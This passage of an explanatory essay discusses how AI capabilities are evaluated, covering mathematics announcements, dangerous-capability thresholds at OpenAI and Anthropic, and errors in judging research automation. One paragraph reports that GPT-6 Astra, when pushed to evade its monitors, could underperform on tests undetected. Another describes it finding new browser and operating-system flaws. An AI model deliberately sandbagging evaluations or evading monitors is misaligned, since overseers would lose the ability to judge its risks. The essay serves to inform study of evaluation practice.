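Many of the best-known AI results in mathematics come from company announcements, not benchmarks. Tao objects that most of this evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out how many attempts a result took, what the computing cost, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody can tell which of them could have produced a given result.

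These omissions can change what a result means. OpenAI's October release is more informative than most because readers know that the company posed about 4,000 problems and reported full solutions to about 6% of them. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic credits its models with solving two open problems in black hole physics. To judge the models' ability from that result, a reader would need to know how many such problems they tried.

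A benchmark with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human help avoids most of Tao's criticisms, but a model can still use earlier literature to skip the intended reasoning. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint to bypass much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding it is a useful research skill, but the evaluator can't count the result as evidence of the reasoning the author wanted to test.

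### Ruling dangerous abilities in or out

Developers also use test scores to judge how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both set capability thresholds, and reaching one can require stronger safeguards. Developers pay particular attention to whether a model can help people cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it can automate AI research.

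A single clear success can show that a model has an ability. Showing that it lacks one is much harder, partly because a model may refuse questions it could answer, and OpenAI describes its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. But OpenAI trains the model to refuse some dangerous questions, and counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%. With refusals counted this cautious way, the model passed the thresholds on three of four biology tests. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability, meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

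Models could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests undetected. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model underperforms unprompted.

Once every new model passes a test for one threshold, the test is saturated and can't show whether a model has reached the next. OpenAI retired two hacking tests for this reason and adopted harder ones, including ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspected that memory had helped. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that. The model scored 39% on a new version that used only flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff. The newer flaws may also have been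 harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

OpenAI supplemented its automatic tests with demonstrations. Its experts gave GPT-6 Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

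This is strong evidence, because a machine can test whether an attack works. But one definition of "Critical" requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI still had to use judgment and chose the more cautious classification.

OpenAI ruled that GPT-6 Astra was below its "High" threshold for AI research. The company had already dropped one older test that was becoming saturated and another because some problems were unsolvable under test conditions. In one replacement, the model has to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI says is below its threshold. With so few bugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 89%, so this test alone can't rule out much. The other tests in the suite also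 set well-defined tasks, such as speeding up code or training a small model.

Anthropic has encountered the same limits. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model without refusals scored in the range for a higher threshold on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic gave the result less weight because the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation. On research automation, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was below the threshold partly because it was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers, a judgment that no automatic test produces.

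To assess biology capabilities, Anthropic now has teams of experts write reports with the model's help, which graders then score. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was saving experts a lot of time but not producing workable plans. Mowshowitz agrees that it stayed below the next biology threshold, but complains that such decisions come down to "vibes" and asks what score would have changed this one. That is a fair request, because a threshold is easy to move when no one has stated what result would cross it.

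### Two opposite errors

An evaluator can miss an important ability because no program can check it. For example, a model that is good at choosing which experiment to run could speed up a laboratory considerably, but its score for fixing bugs wouldn't show this. A test of whether a model can replace researchers could miss it too, because the researchers would still be doing their jobs, only faster.

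For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

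The opposite error is to infer general research ability from success on checkable tasks, and METR's estimate could be an example. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't resolve this question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

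Mathematics has the same ambiguity, since a system could resolve all 68 of Bloom's conjectures and still be poor at deciding what to study next.

Which error is worse depends on the decision. Someone setting safeguards should treat a high score on checkable tasks as a warning and a low score as only weak reassurance. A laboratory director considering replacing researchers with a model should be slower to trust a high score, and first find out whether the model can choose projects that turn out to be worth doing.
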